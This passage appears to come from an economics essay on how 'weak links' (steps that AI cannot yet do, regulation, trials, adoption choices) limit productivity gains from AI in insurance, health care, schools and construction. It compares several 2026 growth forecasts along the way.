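A model that did the same desk work a hundred times as fast would raise the insurer's overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. If the model were no faster than before but could also handle most inspections, covering 95% of the work, the speed-up would rise to 6.9. Whether better models would help a lagging sector therefore depends mostly on whether they can take on new steps. The table also shows why Jones expects the large gains to come late. With instant AI, increasing the share of work it covers from 50% to 80% raises the speed-up from 2 to 5, but increasing it from 95% to 99% raises the speed-up from 20 to 100.

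Some weak links may remain however much the models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will still decide what software to build and answer for the result, because they can choose to keep that work human through liability laws and professional norms. They argue that as AI takes over one kind of decision, that decision stops giving a firm an advantage over its rivals, and people move on to harder decisions.

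Economists who agree about weak links can still produce very different forecasts. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models growth as the gradual replacement of slowly improving people by rapidly improving machines. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites its figures of output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100. In its fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts at least 30% by then, on the assumption that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when AI will be able to do the remaining steps.

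Weak links limit the value of AI more directly than they limit its use. An insurer might run every document through a model and still settle claims only 3.6 times as fast. But once more AI stops saving time, the insurer has little reason to buy it.

### Hospitals, schools and building sites

Weak links make it harder for gains from automated AI research to reach sectors where little of the work is exposed. If we use Arnon's exposure estimates for x in the formula, AI that did every exposed task instantly would let health practitioners get through about 1.30 times as much work, teachers and librarians 1.42 times, and construction trades 1.10 times. AI that was only ten times as fast would already bring most of that gain, with increases to 1.26, 1.36 and 1.09 times. Research that made AI faster or cheaper at the same tasks would therefore add little in these sectors. Larger gains would require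 AI that can do more of the work.

In hospitals, the next limit is permission. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release, while diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. Automated research could make such systems faster to build, but trials would still have to follow patients for as long as the disease takes to develop. Better models could spread much faster in notes, billing and scheduling, which don't need trials.

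Amodei makes a similar point about new medicines. Even if AI could invent a cure for every disease, someone would still have to manufacture the drugs and get them approved. He notes that COVID-19 vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, despite the urgency.

Schools need fewer approvals to adopt AI, but they would have to reorganize more of their work. Preparing a lesson faster doesn't shorten the hour a teacher spends teaching it to thirty children. Better AI could take over some of the teaching, but only if parents and school authorities wanted it to, so the adoption ceiling depends heavily on their choices.

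AI research could make the biggest difference in construction, because so little of the work is exposed now. Patel argues that robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms. People can learn to control existing robots remotely with very little practice, so the machines are already good enough for much useful work but lack algorithms that learn as quickly as people do. If that is right, automated AI research could raise the exposure of construction trades far above 8.9% without better machines.

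Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to explain why progress may be slower. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving brought better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. A robot that lifts steel beams near people would face the same limit. Manufacturers would also have to build the robots and contractors would have to buy them, which software research can't do for them.
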